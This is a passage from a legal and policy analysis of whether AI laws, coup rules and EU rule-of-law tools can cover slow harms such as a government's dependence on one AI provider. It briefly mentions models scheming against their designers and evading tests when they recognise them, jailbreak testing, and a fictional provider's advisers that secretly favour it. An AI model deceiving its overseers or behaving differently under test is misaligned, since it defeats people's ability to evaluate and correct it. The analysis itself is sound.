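California's approach soon reached Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of June's Great American AI Act, restored the single-incident requirement but is broader than California's law in some ways. It covers help with cyber weapons and makes theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it has not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

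In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune worked on a bill of their own. Gold (2026) quotes Cruz in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* as saying the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a shorter list than California's. The negotiators had not published the draft. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

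The companies' proposals have a similar focus. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 recommends a definition in line with SB 53's and asks developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, proposes that Congress adopt the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The risks it lists are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend); and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

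Event-based terms can be vague too, which weakens the argument from fair notice. Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability rely on the term. Khan also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan calls the focus on extreme risks defensible, because those are the risks that could lead to catastrophe, but also convenient for the companies, because it leaves out everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination that cost them money to prevent.

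Recursive self-improvement is an odd item on a list of this kind because it is a trend that need not involve any incident. OpenAI nonetheless wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to develop ways of measuring it and keep policymakers informed. Khan objects that nobody has an agreed measure yet. Still, OpenAI's request suggests that the companies do not oppose, in principle, government monitoring of a gradual change before any damage occurs. They have proposed such monitoring for what AI can do, but not for how far institutions depend on it.

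### Could a later review add slow harms?

Anthropic expects that the set of covered risks "may need to be adjusted over time". It chose the current four because their harms could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Dependence on one provider could be harder to reverse than many cyberattacks, since the hypothetical country would need more than five years to return to manual work if it started in year 5. It is harder to argue that the harm is severe, because nobody in the country has suffered a measurable loss.

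Even if a regulator accepted the argument, adding dependence to the list would achieve little unless the regulator also changed the definition, which requires death, injury or damage. Anthropic's proposed annual review covers the criteria that determine which developers the law regulates, but not the definition of catastrophe.

The House bills have similar limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years, but it could only raise them, so a review could exempt companies from the law but not bring more under it. The Great American AI Act would have had CAISI's director recommend each year whether to update "key definitions". The Future of Privacy Forum likens this to California's review, which covers only who is regulated. New York's regulator has more freedom to recommend changes, but a legislature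 would still have to act on them.

### The risk of preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could make the omission national. If Congress adopted an event-based definition and barred states from regulating the same subject, no state could try a broader one. The proposals differ widely in how much state law they would override. The Great American AI Act would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but judges it harmful overall because courts would probably read that phrase broadly. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed a California law on publishing summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophe, among the laws the act would override.

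The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, it would block new state duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leave states free to act on consumer protection and the protection of minors. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. OpenAI wants to block state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan expects to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it precisely. Anthropic would accept preemption only under a strong federal law, and only for the functions that law covers. The coalition behind ARI's letter wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

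Under the FRONTIER Act, a state probably could not require developers to assess their effect on the independence of public institutions, because that would be a new duty of risk transparency. But a state could probably still order its own tax office to keep a second supplier or enough trained staff, because that order would bind the office and not the developer. Preemption would therefore be a much greater threat to broader definitions in frontier AI laws than to rules on how governments buy AI.

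Khan warns that Congress could remove state laws years before federal testing methods exist, leaving neither in force. Bullock argues for a federal law because the Commerce Department has far more capacity to write and update detailed regulations than any state agency. That capacity would help with auditing, but the department could not change a definition that Congress had written into the statute. The ownership filings that New York and Illinois require could also disappear, since the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft had no equivalent. Those filings are the closest thing in the state laws to a record of who controls a developer.

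## How the law on coups has dealt with gradual takeovers

Laws on coups faced the problem of slow, lawful takeovers decades before AI laws did. From the 1980s onwards, governments adopted rules that cut off aid to states whose armies had seized power, or suspended those states from international organisations. These rules depended on an event, much as SB 53 does. Meanwhile, elected leaders were learning to stay in power without soldiers by rewriting constitutions, packing courts and changing election rules. Lawmakers had to decide whether to keep the existing trigger, broaden it or write a new one.

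### Collapse and retrogression

In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), the law professors Huq and Ginsburg distinguish two ways of losing a democracy. Authoritarian reversion is a rapid and nearly complete collapse, most often through a military coup. Constitutional retrogression is a gradual erosion of competitive elections, of the rights to political speech and association, and of the rule of law in courts and public administration. All three must erode together, so a government that packs the courts but still has fair elections and a free press would not qualify. Their shorter Just Security piece, *The U.S. Constitution and the Risk of Democratic Backsliding*, adds that retrogression usually ends in a regime that mixes democratic and authoritarian elements.

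Retrogression often breaks no law. University of Chicago Magazine's *Can democracy survive*, an article about Ginsburg and Huq's research, reports significant backsliding in 25 countries since the Second World War and gives Hungary as an example of consolidation through proper parliamentary procedure. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, enough to change the constitution alone. It passed a new constitution, rewrote the election rules, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. In 2014, Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum needed to keep its two-thirds majority.

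Hungary's 2011 laws on judges' retirement and elections each resembled laws in other democracies, many of which make judges retire in their sixties or have voting systems that favour the largest party. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele distrusts checklists of democratic institutions partly because they assess each law separately. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the new retirement age in 2012 because it discriminated by age. Many of the judges who had been forced to retire took compensation and never returned to their posts.

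Retrogression is easier to identify in hindsight than while it is happening. Courts usually review one law at a time, when someone harmed by that law brings a complaint, but the harm in a case like Hungary's comes mostly from the laws' combined effect. Huq and Ginsburg find that even the US Constitution's checks against retrogression are "surprisingly weak".

### The American coup clause

Congress wrote its first coup clause in 1984 for El Salvador alone and extended it to other aid recipients the following year, according to Lawfare's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*. Congress has renewed it in annual spending laws ever since, now as section 7008. The clause bars direct aid to a national government once the country's "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'etat or decree", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S.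 Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). Since late 2011 it has also covered a coup or decree in which the military plays a decisive role. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office.

The clause can work quickly after an ordinary coup. Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and the State Department announced the next day that the restriction applied. It also applied the clause after coups in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso between 2020 and 2022. In Niger, where the United States had a drone base and about a thousand troops, the finding came 76 days after the coup. US officials avoided the word "coup", although, as Lawfare explained at the time, the law depends on policymakers' assessment of the facts, with advice from State Department lawyers, and not on the label.

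The executive branch can therefore block the clause by not making the assessment. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, a year after his election, the Obama administration concluded that the law did not oblige it to decide whether a coup had taken place. It later held back some military aid as a matter of policy, but the clause never applied to Egypt, which was receiving about $1.3 billion in such aid each year. Congress added a waiver for the 2023 budget year. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 edition describes the waiver as subject to consultation with the spending committees. The waiver weakens the penalty, but it may also have made officials more willing to declare a coup, since doing so no longer has to end every programme.

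The clause is harder to apply when nobody removes an elected leader. In April 2021, Chad's president died of wounds from a battle with rebels, and a military council led by his son took power. Nobody had deposed the president, and the United States did not apply the restriction.

Tunisia was a harder case. On 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament and lifted its members' immunity, citing an emergency article of the constitution. Troops kept members out of the building. In September Saied gave himself the power to legislate by decree. Over the next ten months he dissolved the council that protected judges' independence and then parliament, dismissed 57 judges in a day, and won a referendum on a new constitution. Fewer than a third of voters took part in the referendum.

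Voters had elected Saied in 2019, and he was still in office. The prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, was the head of government under the constitution, and Saied had dismissed him by decree, so a lawyer could have argued that section 7008 applied. But Mechichi had never stood for election. He had won a confidence vote in parliament, and the statute does not define "duly elected". The lawyer would also have had to show that the soldiers played a decisive role and did more than guard a gate.

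The State Department never made the finding. The Biden administration instead asked Congress for about half as much aid to Tunisia for 2023 as it had the year before, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, held back a grant of nearly $500 million. Both steps were discretionary. Saied's later decrees did more to entrench him than the events of July, but they were even less likely to meet the clause because they deposed no head of government.

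### Coup rules for sitting leaders

African governments tried to cover gradual takeovers by widening the definition of the event that triggers a response. The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007 and in force since 2012, lists five kinds of "unconstitutional changes of government" in article 23. Four come from the 2000 Lomé declaration: coups, interventions by mercenaries, takeovers by rebels, and a government's refusal to hand over power after losing an election. The fifth is any amendment of the constitution or of legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". If the African Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council finds an unconstitutional change and diplomacy fails, it must suspend the country.

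On a natural reading, the fifth item covers a president who removes term limits. But the opening words of article 23, as the African Court reproduces them, refer to "illegal means of accessing or maintaining power". A president whose parliament amended the constitution by the correct procedure can reply that nothing illegal happened. The charter doesn't define the principles of democratic change, so the president can add that elections will continue and voters can still choose someone else. IPSS's *The Loophole in Chapter 8 Article 23 (D) and (E)* (2023), a policy brief from Addis Ababa University's Institute for Peace and Security Studies, examines whether the gap permits unconstitutional changes "in disguise".

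Guinea went through both a gradual takeover and a coup within two years. President Alpha Condé had reached the two-term limit. In March 2020 he held a referendum on a new constitution, which the opposition boycotted, and then argued that his earlier terms no longer counted. He won a third term that October, after protests in which security forces killed dozens of people. The African Union did not suspend Guinea then, but it did so five days after soldiers overthrew Condé on 5 September 2021.

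The African Union has never suspended a country solely for amending its constitution. Some of the governments that would have to vote for a suspension have changed their own term limits, and others may want to. In 2015 the West African bloc ECOWAS considered limiting every president in the region to two terms, a rule that would have required no judgement about democratic principles. Gambia and Togo objected, and ECOWAS dropped it. In 2024 Togo replaced its presidential system with a parliamentary one in which the same leader could stay on without term limits, and the African Union did not suspend it. *The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, by Wiebusch, Aniekwe and colleagues, traces a long struggle over how far governments should answer to continental institutions on these issues.

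Judges have used the charter more boldly. Benin's parliament, which had no opposition members after the 2019 election, revised the constitution that November. A year later the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Benin to repeal the revision. It relied on article 10, which requires national consensus for constitutional amendments, so it did not have to decide whether the new text endangered democracy. In September 2022, 14 months after Saied's takeover in Tunisia, the court ruled on a Tunisian lawyer's complaint and ordered the country to repeal his decrees and return to constitutional democracy within two years. Neither government complied, and both withdrew the right of individuals to bring new cases.

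The Organization of American States (OAS) faced a takeover by an incumbent in April 1992, when Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress with the army's support and stayed in office. Nine years later, in Lima, the OAS adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which covers both an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" and an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime" that seriously impairs that order. An alteration lets governments assess the situation and attempt diplomacy, but suspending a member requires an interruption and the votes of two thirds of the member states.

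The OAS has used the suspension article only once, against Honduras in 2009. Soldiers had put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica, and the OAS voted six days later, with no state against. It responded far more slowly to Venezuela, where presidents had been weakening courts and the press since Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. The organisation's secretary general, Luis Almagro, invoked the charter in May 2016, after the Supreme Court had spent months annulling the acts of the opposition-controlled parliament. Governments used the charter's wording for gradual change only after a sudden event. They agreed in April 2017 that an alteration had occurred, five days after the court announced that it would take over parliament's powers.

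In June 2018, 19 members of the Organization of American States voted for a resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela, five fewer than suspension required. Several Caribbean states that bought Venezuelan oil on easy credit abstained or voted against. Venezuela had already announced in 2017 that it was leaving the organisation. The word "alteration" in the Inter-American Democratic Charter gave governments a basis for an official finding. Some later refused to recognise President Nicolás Maduro's new term, but the finding did not restore parliament's powers.

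### Article 7 of the EU treaty

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which protects values such as democracy, human rights and the rule of law, requires no event. Governments can first determine that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach", which requires the European Parliament's consent and the agreement of four fifths of the other member states, or 21 of 26. To find a "serious and persistent breach", all the other governments must agree. A qualified majority can suspend rights such as the country's vote only after that finding. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, divides the article into a preventive and a punitive part and notes its nickname, the "nuclear option".

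The European Commission first used Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union against Poland, where the Law and Justice party had come to power in late 2015. It opened a dialogue in January 2016 and proposed a finding of clear risk in December 2017, by which time it counted more than 13 new laws affecting the whole structure of the justice system. This charge would be hard to bring under an event trigger because it concerned the laws taken together. The member governments never voted on the proposal. Hungary and Poland had each promised to veto any later sanctions on the other, which ruled out the stage that requires unanimity. But the two could not have stopped 21 other governments from approving the first stage, and it evidently never came to a vote because many of the others preferred to keep talking.

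The Court of Justice put more pressure on Poland, ordering it in October 2021 to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. The court later halved the rate, but the penalties still came to roughly half a billion euros, which the Commission deducted from Poland's EU funds. The governing party lost its majority in the October 2023 election. Eleven weeks after Donald Tusk became prime minister, the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds, and in May 2024 it withdrew the Article 7 proposal. It did so based on a reform plan that parliament had mostly not yet passed, and President Andrzej Duda later blocked important parts of the plan.

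The European Parliament made the request for Hungary in September 2018, more than eight years after Orbán returned to power. The Council, where the governments meet, held hearings but never voted. In November 2025 Parliament said in a resolution, passed by 415 votes to 193, that the situation had worsened considerably since the procedure began (summarised in the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*). Eunews (2025) quotes Tineke Strik, the member responsible for the file, blaming the Commission and the Council for allowing "a continuous erosion of democracy".

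### Rules on EU money

The EU's other, narrower response was a conditionality regulation, which has applied since January 2021. It lets governments withhold money from a member state whose breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". This requires a qualified majority of 55 percent of governments representing 65 percent of the population, so no country can veto a penalty alone.

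Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, and EU leaders had agreed that the Commission would wait for the ruling before applying it. In February 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the regulation, partly because it protects the budget and does not punish breaches of EU values as such. The Commission opened its case against Hungary that April and later proposed suspending €7.5 billion. In December the Council suspended €6.3 billion as part of a deal in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on a loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. The case took less than eight months, but it ended more than 12 years after Hungary's decline began.

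The EU also withheld money under the separate rules for its regional funds and pandemic recovery fund. By the end of 2026, the four procedures had produced very different results.

| Procedure against Hungary | What it protects | Money withheld | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 7 | The EU's values | None | Open since 2018, no vote in the Council |
| Conditionality regulation | The EU budget, mainly against corruption | €6.3 billion | €4.2 billion released in October 2026 |
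| Conditions on regional funds | Judicial independence, academic freedom and other rights | Up to about €22 billion, including the €6.3 billion | €10.2 billion released in 2023, a further €2.2 billion agreed in May 2026 |
| Conditions on the recovery fund | Judicial independence and anti-corruption controls | More than €10 billion | All but one condition met, according to the Commission |

Hungary loses suspended money that it does not recover within two years. The €2.1 billion missing from the second row roughly matches the commitments that expired this way at the end of 2024 and 2025, so Hungary had already suffered a permanent penalty before its government changed.

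Money also gave Hungary something to bargain over, because a precise legal condition doesn't prevent bargaining if the officials applying it also need the country's vote. In December 2023 the Commission decided that new laws on the courts had met the conditions for €10.2 billion in regional funds. The decision came a day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine, though Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) also describes a real reform, a system for allocating Supreme Court cases without human interference. Parliament sued the Commission over the release, and Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that in February 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, sided with Parliament and argued that the Commission had little discretion.

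The penalties also affected people who had no part in the decisions. The Council barred new EU funding for Hungarian universities that the government had turned over to trusts, whose boards included politicians from the governing party. Six of the universities went to court. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, doubts that universities so dependent on the state could have resisted the change. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), exchange and research programmes could resume in spring 2027, more than four years after the ban.

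Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election by a landslide on 12 April 2026 (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*), ending Orbán's 16 years in office. By late May the new government had a deal with the Commission on €16.4 billion. It gave notice of its anti-corruption measures on 9 September, and the Council released the €4.2 billion on 13 October. In November, Euronews reported that the penalty for the one unmet condition on the recovery money was likely to be "minimal" (*Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

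It is hard to know how much the withheld money contributed to Orbán's defeat. Magyar had promised voters he would recover it, but Hungary also had a weak economy and a series of scandals. In both Poland and Hungary, governments gave up little during years of EU pressure, and most of the change came after an election that the opposition could still win. If the incumbents had made elections unwinnable for the opposition, the EU would probably have kept withholding money without a comparable result.

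Repairing institutions can also look like eroding them. Hungary's new government said that it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation in a few months, so a trigger that counted changes to institutions would have flagged it at least as readily as Orbán's. A body applying an open standard can consider whether changes repair or erode institutions, but its members have interests of their own. In September 2026, Parliament seemed to be moving toward ending the Article 7 case, with a final decision expected early in 2027. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that by December, Socialist members were demanding more reforms and the question had become entangled in negotiations over Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

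### The invented country under these tests

In the invented country, AI systems take over most decisions and one company comes to supply 90 percent of the systems. The American clause would not apply in any of the five years, because the head of government stays in office. Article 23 of the African Charter would not apply either, because it requires an amendment to the constitution or other legal instruments, and the ministries bought the software under the existing rules. There could be an "unconstitutional alteration" under the Inter-American charter only if the constitution requires someone to fill the oversight posts.

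The vacancies would matter more if the country belonged to the EU. Nine empty posts out of twelve could support a finding of a clear risk under Article 7, but it is hard to imagine 21 governments voting for it without a hostile leader to point to. The conditionality regulation offers a better chance because it covers the proper functioning of the authorities that audit EU spending. If some of the empty posts belonged to auditors of EU-funded procurement, and the Commission opened a case at the start of year 4, when seven of the twelve posts were vacant, the Council would decide about eight months later at the speed of the Hungarian case. By then the ministries would be losing thousands more of the 7,000 staff who could still do the work by hand, and the regulation gives the Council no ground for objecting to that.

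The government could easily satisfy the Commission by filling the auditors' posts, but it would still depend on one company. That company would have no duty to explain its actions to anyone, because all of these laws place their duties on states.

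## AI bills and treaties that name erosion without a threshold

A few legal texts about AI name slow harm, but they all rely on an open-ended standard rather than a numerical threshold. The main ones are a US Senate bill, a Council of Europe treaty and the EU's law on large online platforms. Only the EU law has been enforced.

### The erosion clause in S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as California's SB 53. The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines as an incident involving any of six things. The fourth is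 "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and no minimum loss.

The clause covers erosion only as part of an "incident", a word that the bill leaves undefined and that normally means something with a date. A court might still apply the clause to gradual erosion, because judges try to give every clause some effect, and this one would have almost none if it covered only sudden events. The word "and" is a bigger problem because, read literally, it requires civil liberties, competition and labour markets all to erode, much as Huq and Ginsburg's definition of retrogression requires three kinds of decline at once. In the invented country, competition among AI suppliers has clearly eroded by year 5, when one company has 90 percent of the systems. But nobody has lost a civil liberty, and the departure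 of 38,000 caseworkers over four years might not count as damage to the national labour market.

The bill also requires more for erosion than for the dangers listed next to it. A "risk" of weaponisation by an adversary or a "threat" to critical infrastructure is enough, but erosion has to be taking place. The sixth item, an attempt to cause any of the other five, is little help because nobody in the invented country is trying to erode anything. The table below compares the other five. No court has interpreted the bill, so the middle column is only a reading of its words.

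| What the incident must involve | Is a risk enough? | Could a test of the model reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Unclear | Often |
| Weaponisation by an adversary | Yes | Partly, by measuring how much help the model gives |
| Threat to critical infrastructure | Yes | Partly, by measuring the model's skill at cyberattacks |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | No | Hardly |
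| Scheming, meaning deception of designers or operators | No | Often, unless the model recognises the test |

Under S. 2938, the department would try to jailbreak each system (trick it into ignoring its safety rules) and run other adversarial tests and blind evaluations. These tests show how a model responds to inputs, but whether an institution is eroding depends on facts outside the model. Suppose the invented provider sells the same model to two tax offices, one with all its experienced staff and one with only 5 percent of them left. The model gets the same score in both cases, but only the second office depends on it. The score can even be misleading. If the provider halves the model's error rate between year 3 and year 4, testers will report an improvement, which gives ministries a good reason to review fewer decisions and let more staff go.

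Tests could still catch some relevant behaviour. In the fictional example, Apex makes advisers that secretly favour it. A tester could ask them for the same economic forecast with and without Apex's interests at stake, and compare the answers. A ministry could also test the institution itself by switching off its AI systems in one regional office for a week and counting the cases that staff clear by hand. In the invented country, that count would fall every year. But the ministry would have to agree to the experiment, and S. 2938 places duties only on developers.

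Every developer above the computing threshold would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) on request, whether or not its systems posed a risk of erosion. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A finding that a system was likely to erode civil liberties would not block its release. The department would give the developer a formal report and use the results in a plan for permanent federal oversight, due in Congress within 360 days of enactment and updated every year. Since the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, the first plan might rest on only nine months of testing.

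The yearly plan is the most promising part of the bill for addressing slow harms. It must evaluate the potential of tested systems to threaten economic competition and undermine civil liberties, even if no incident has occurred. The bill's list of materials is only illustrative, so an energy secretary worried about dependence could ask developers for sales figures and tell Congress, for example, that one company's share of the government's AI systems had risen from 35 to 50 percent in a year. But the plan has to draw directly on the programme's data and lessons, so a secretary could legally leave such figures out.

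The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the invented country had passed the bill at the start of year 1, testing would stop at the end of year 7, two or three years after the ministries became unable to work without their provider. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

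### Article 5 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 5 obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems "to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice (Council of Europe, 2024).

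The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) acknowledges that the term "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. It suggests what governments may wish to protect, including effective oversight of the executive, a balance of powers between national and local government, political pluralism and free elections. These examples are much closer to the invented country's troubles than anything in SB 53. The country's oversight of the executive would be hard to call effective, since nine of the twelve oversight posts are empty.

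But those posts are empty because officials were slow to fill them, and Article 5 concerns the use of AI to undermine institutions. The English wording could cover any use that undermines them, or only uses intended to do so. The French text, which has equal authority, reads "utilisés pour porter atteinte", and "pour" suggests intent. If intent is required, Article 5 does not cover ministries that only wanted to pay benefits faster. The explanatory report gives some support to the wider reading. It recommends weighing risks to democracy before using AI in sensitive settings, tells governments to consider "power asymmetries", and names the distribution of welfare benefits as a use that could change the relationship between citizens and government.

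The convention binds only its parties, mostly states, but they must also apply it to companies that act for public bodies. The explanatory report mentions procurement and contractors, so the invented government would have to apply the convention to its provider's systems, however little computing power was used to train them. For other private activity, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection during the negotiations, partly by choosing this indirect approach to companies. But Stoyanova also argues that the convention's abstract wording does not by itself make its obligations weak.

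The convention doesn't apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though it still covers ordinary police work. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy. These exemptions would make little difference to systems that handle benefits and taxes. If the same provider also supplied the intelligence services, its hold on the government would be stronger, and the government could leave the intelligence work out of any assessment. The convention doesn't expressly regulate markets, so the provider's 90 percent share would matter only through its effect on institutions.

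Two later articles might do more for the invented country than Article 5. Article 16 requires parties to assess and reduce risks to democracy throughout a system's life, and the Council of Europe lists duration and reversibility among the factors to weigh. A ministry that did this honestly would have to record that returning to manual work would take longer each year. Article 15 covers AI decisions that affect human rights, including many decisions on benefits. The explanatory report suggests review by people with the necessary competence, training and authority as a safeguard. A government that took this seriously would have to keep far more than 2,000 people who can do the work, because reviewers who have never decided cases by hand will find it hard to judge whether the software decided correctly.

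A government that ignored all this would face little pressure from the other parties. Their representatives would meet in a conference that can identify problems, propose amendments and make non-binding recommendations. Each government also decides for itself whether a use of AI is so incompatible with democracy that it needs a ban. In the invented country, the ministries that bought the systems would probably have a large say in that decision.

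The convention is not yet in force. According to Stoyanova, it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, the four ratifications still needed must include three by members.

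### "Society as a whole" in the EU's AI Act

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies by enforcing its own AI Act. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers negative effects on "society as a whole". That sounds broad enough to include a government's dependence on one company, but the risk must also be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

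*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls this a conceptual error, since older and smaller models can do widespread damage too. It considers three readings of "specific" and concludes that the prevailing one covers a risk only if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others. Dependence fits this reading badly, because a tax office that has lost its experienced staff depends just as much on a five-year-old model as on a new one. Even if only the most advanced models were good enough to replace the caseworkers, the risk would count in the early years and then stop counting as ordinary models caught up, while the office still had no staff to go back to.

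The Act's July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, narrows the phrase further. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other kinds of risk, including risks to society as a whole, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will have much effect. They describe the list as a compromise between those who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. Companies also wanted to be able to estimate their costs. The resulting list is much like California's, although the Act started from far broader wording.

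### The Digital Services Act in practice

Hacker and colleagues think the EU's older Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. As in SB 53, a numerical threshold determines which companies are covered, but the Act sets no such threshold for the harms they must consider. The Act also covers lawful content and lawful design choices, and a risk doesn't have to affect the market to count.

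Most of the largest companies published their first assessments in November 2024. Many rated each risk before and after counting their safeguards, and the second rating was lower. They wrote mainly about disinformation, impersonation and networks of fake accounts when discussing elections, and described measures such as labels, fact-checking and links to official voting information. Civil society groups that analysed the reports objected that the companies concentrated on what users post and said too little about how the design of their services might contribute. The groups also found little data that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards worked. Ratings without such data are of little use for detecting slow change, because a company can rate a growing risk as moderate every year.

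Still, the European Commission has acted on the open wording, once before anything had gone wrong. On 30 April 2024, five weeks before the European Parliament elections, it opened a case against Meta. One reason was that Meta planned to close CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow political content, without an adequate replacement. Meta soon added 27 live public displays to the tool, one for each member state, and kept it running until August. The result was modest, but an event-based law would not have given the Commission grounds to act.

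The better-known case followed a specific event, Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had campaigned largely on TikTok, won the first round in November. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, and 11 days later the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. A year later, the Commission had accepted TikTok's promises on a separate matter, the company's public register of advertisements, but had published no finding on the election.

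In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising register and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. This fine did not rest on the open standard either, but on specific duties that are fairly easy to check. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier with wider concerns, including X's effect on civic discourse, but damage to public debate is much harder to prove than missing information in a register.

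Hacker and colleagues summarise several explanations that critics of open standards in EU law give for this pattern. The Digital Services Act lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with companies. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can also assess the same platform by respectable methods and reach incompatible conclusions, with no principled way to choose between them. Financial regulators have clearer mandates and agreed indicators for systemic risk, so their discretion has a stronger democratic basis. But precise rules don't remove political pressure. Less than three weeks after the fine against X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country.

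These weaknesses matter less for a duty to investigate and publish, because a company that disagrees with the Commission about what civic discourse means can still answer questions about how its service works. The Act also gives vetted researchers a right to data for studying systemic risks. Over time, that access may be more useful than the assessments, because researchers can track the same quantity from year to year regardless of what the company writes.

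The Act would not apply to the invented country's ministries, because their software is not a platform or a search engine. If the provider also ran a search service with 45 million users, it would have to assess that service "and its related systems", a phrase whose limits are unclear. Its lawyers would argue, probably correctly, that the software behind benefit decisions is a separate product. The provider would then have to assess whether its search results distort political debate, but not whether the government could function without the provider.

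Hacker and colleagues propose categories that would fit the invented country better. They distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise, the last being the integration of AI into governance, law enforcement and finance. They look for harm on a large scale, harm to a group or institution beyond the sum of individual losses, harm that may be irreversible, and effects that spread through connected systems. By year 5 the country clearly meets the tests for scale and spread, since one faulty update could disrupt benefits, tax and procurement at once. It is less clear whether it has suffered a collective harm, which depends on whether losing the ability to govern without one supplier is itself a harm or only makes later harm more likely.

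### When market concentration counts as systemic risk

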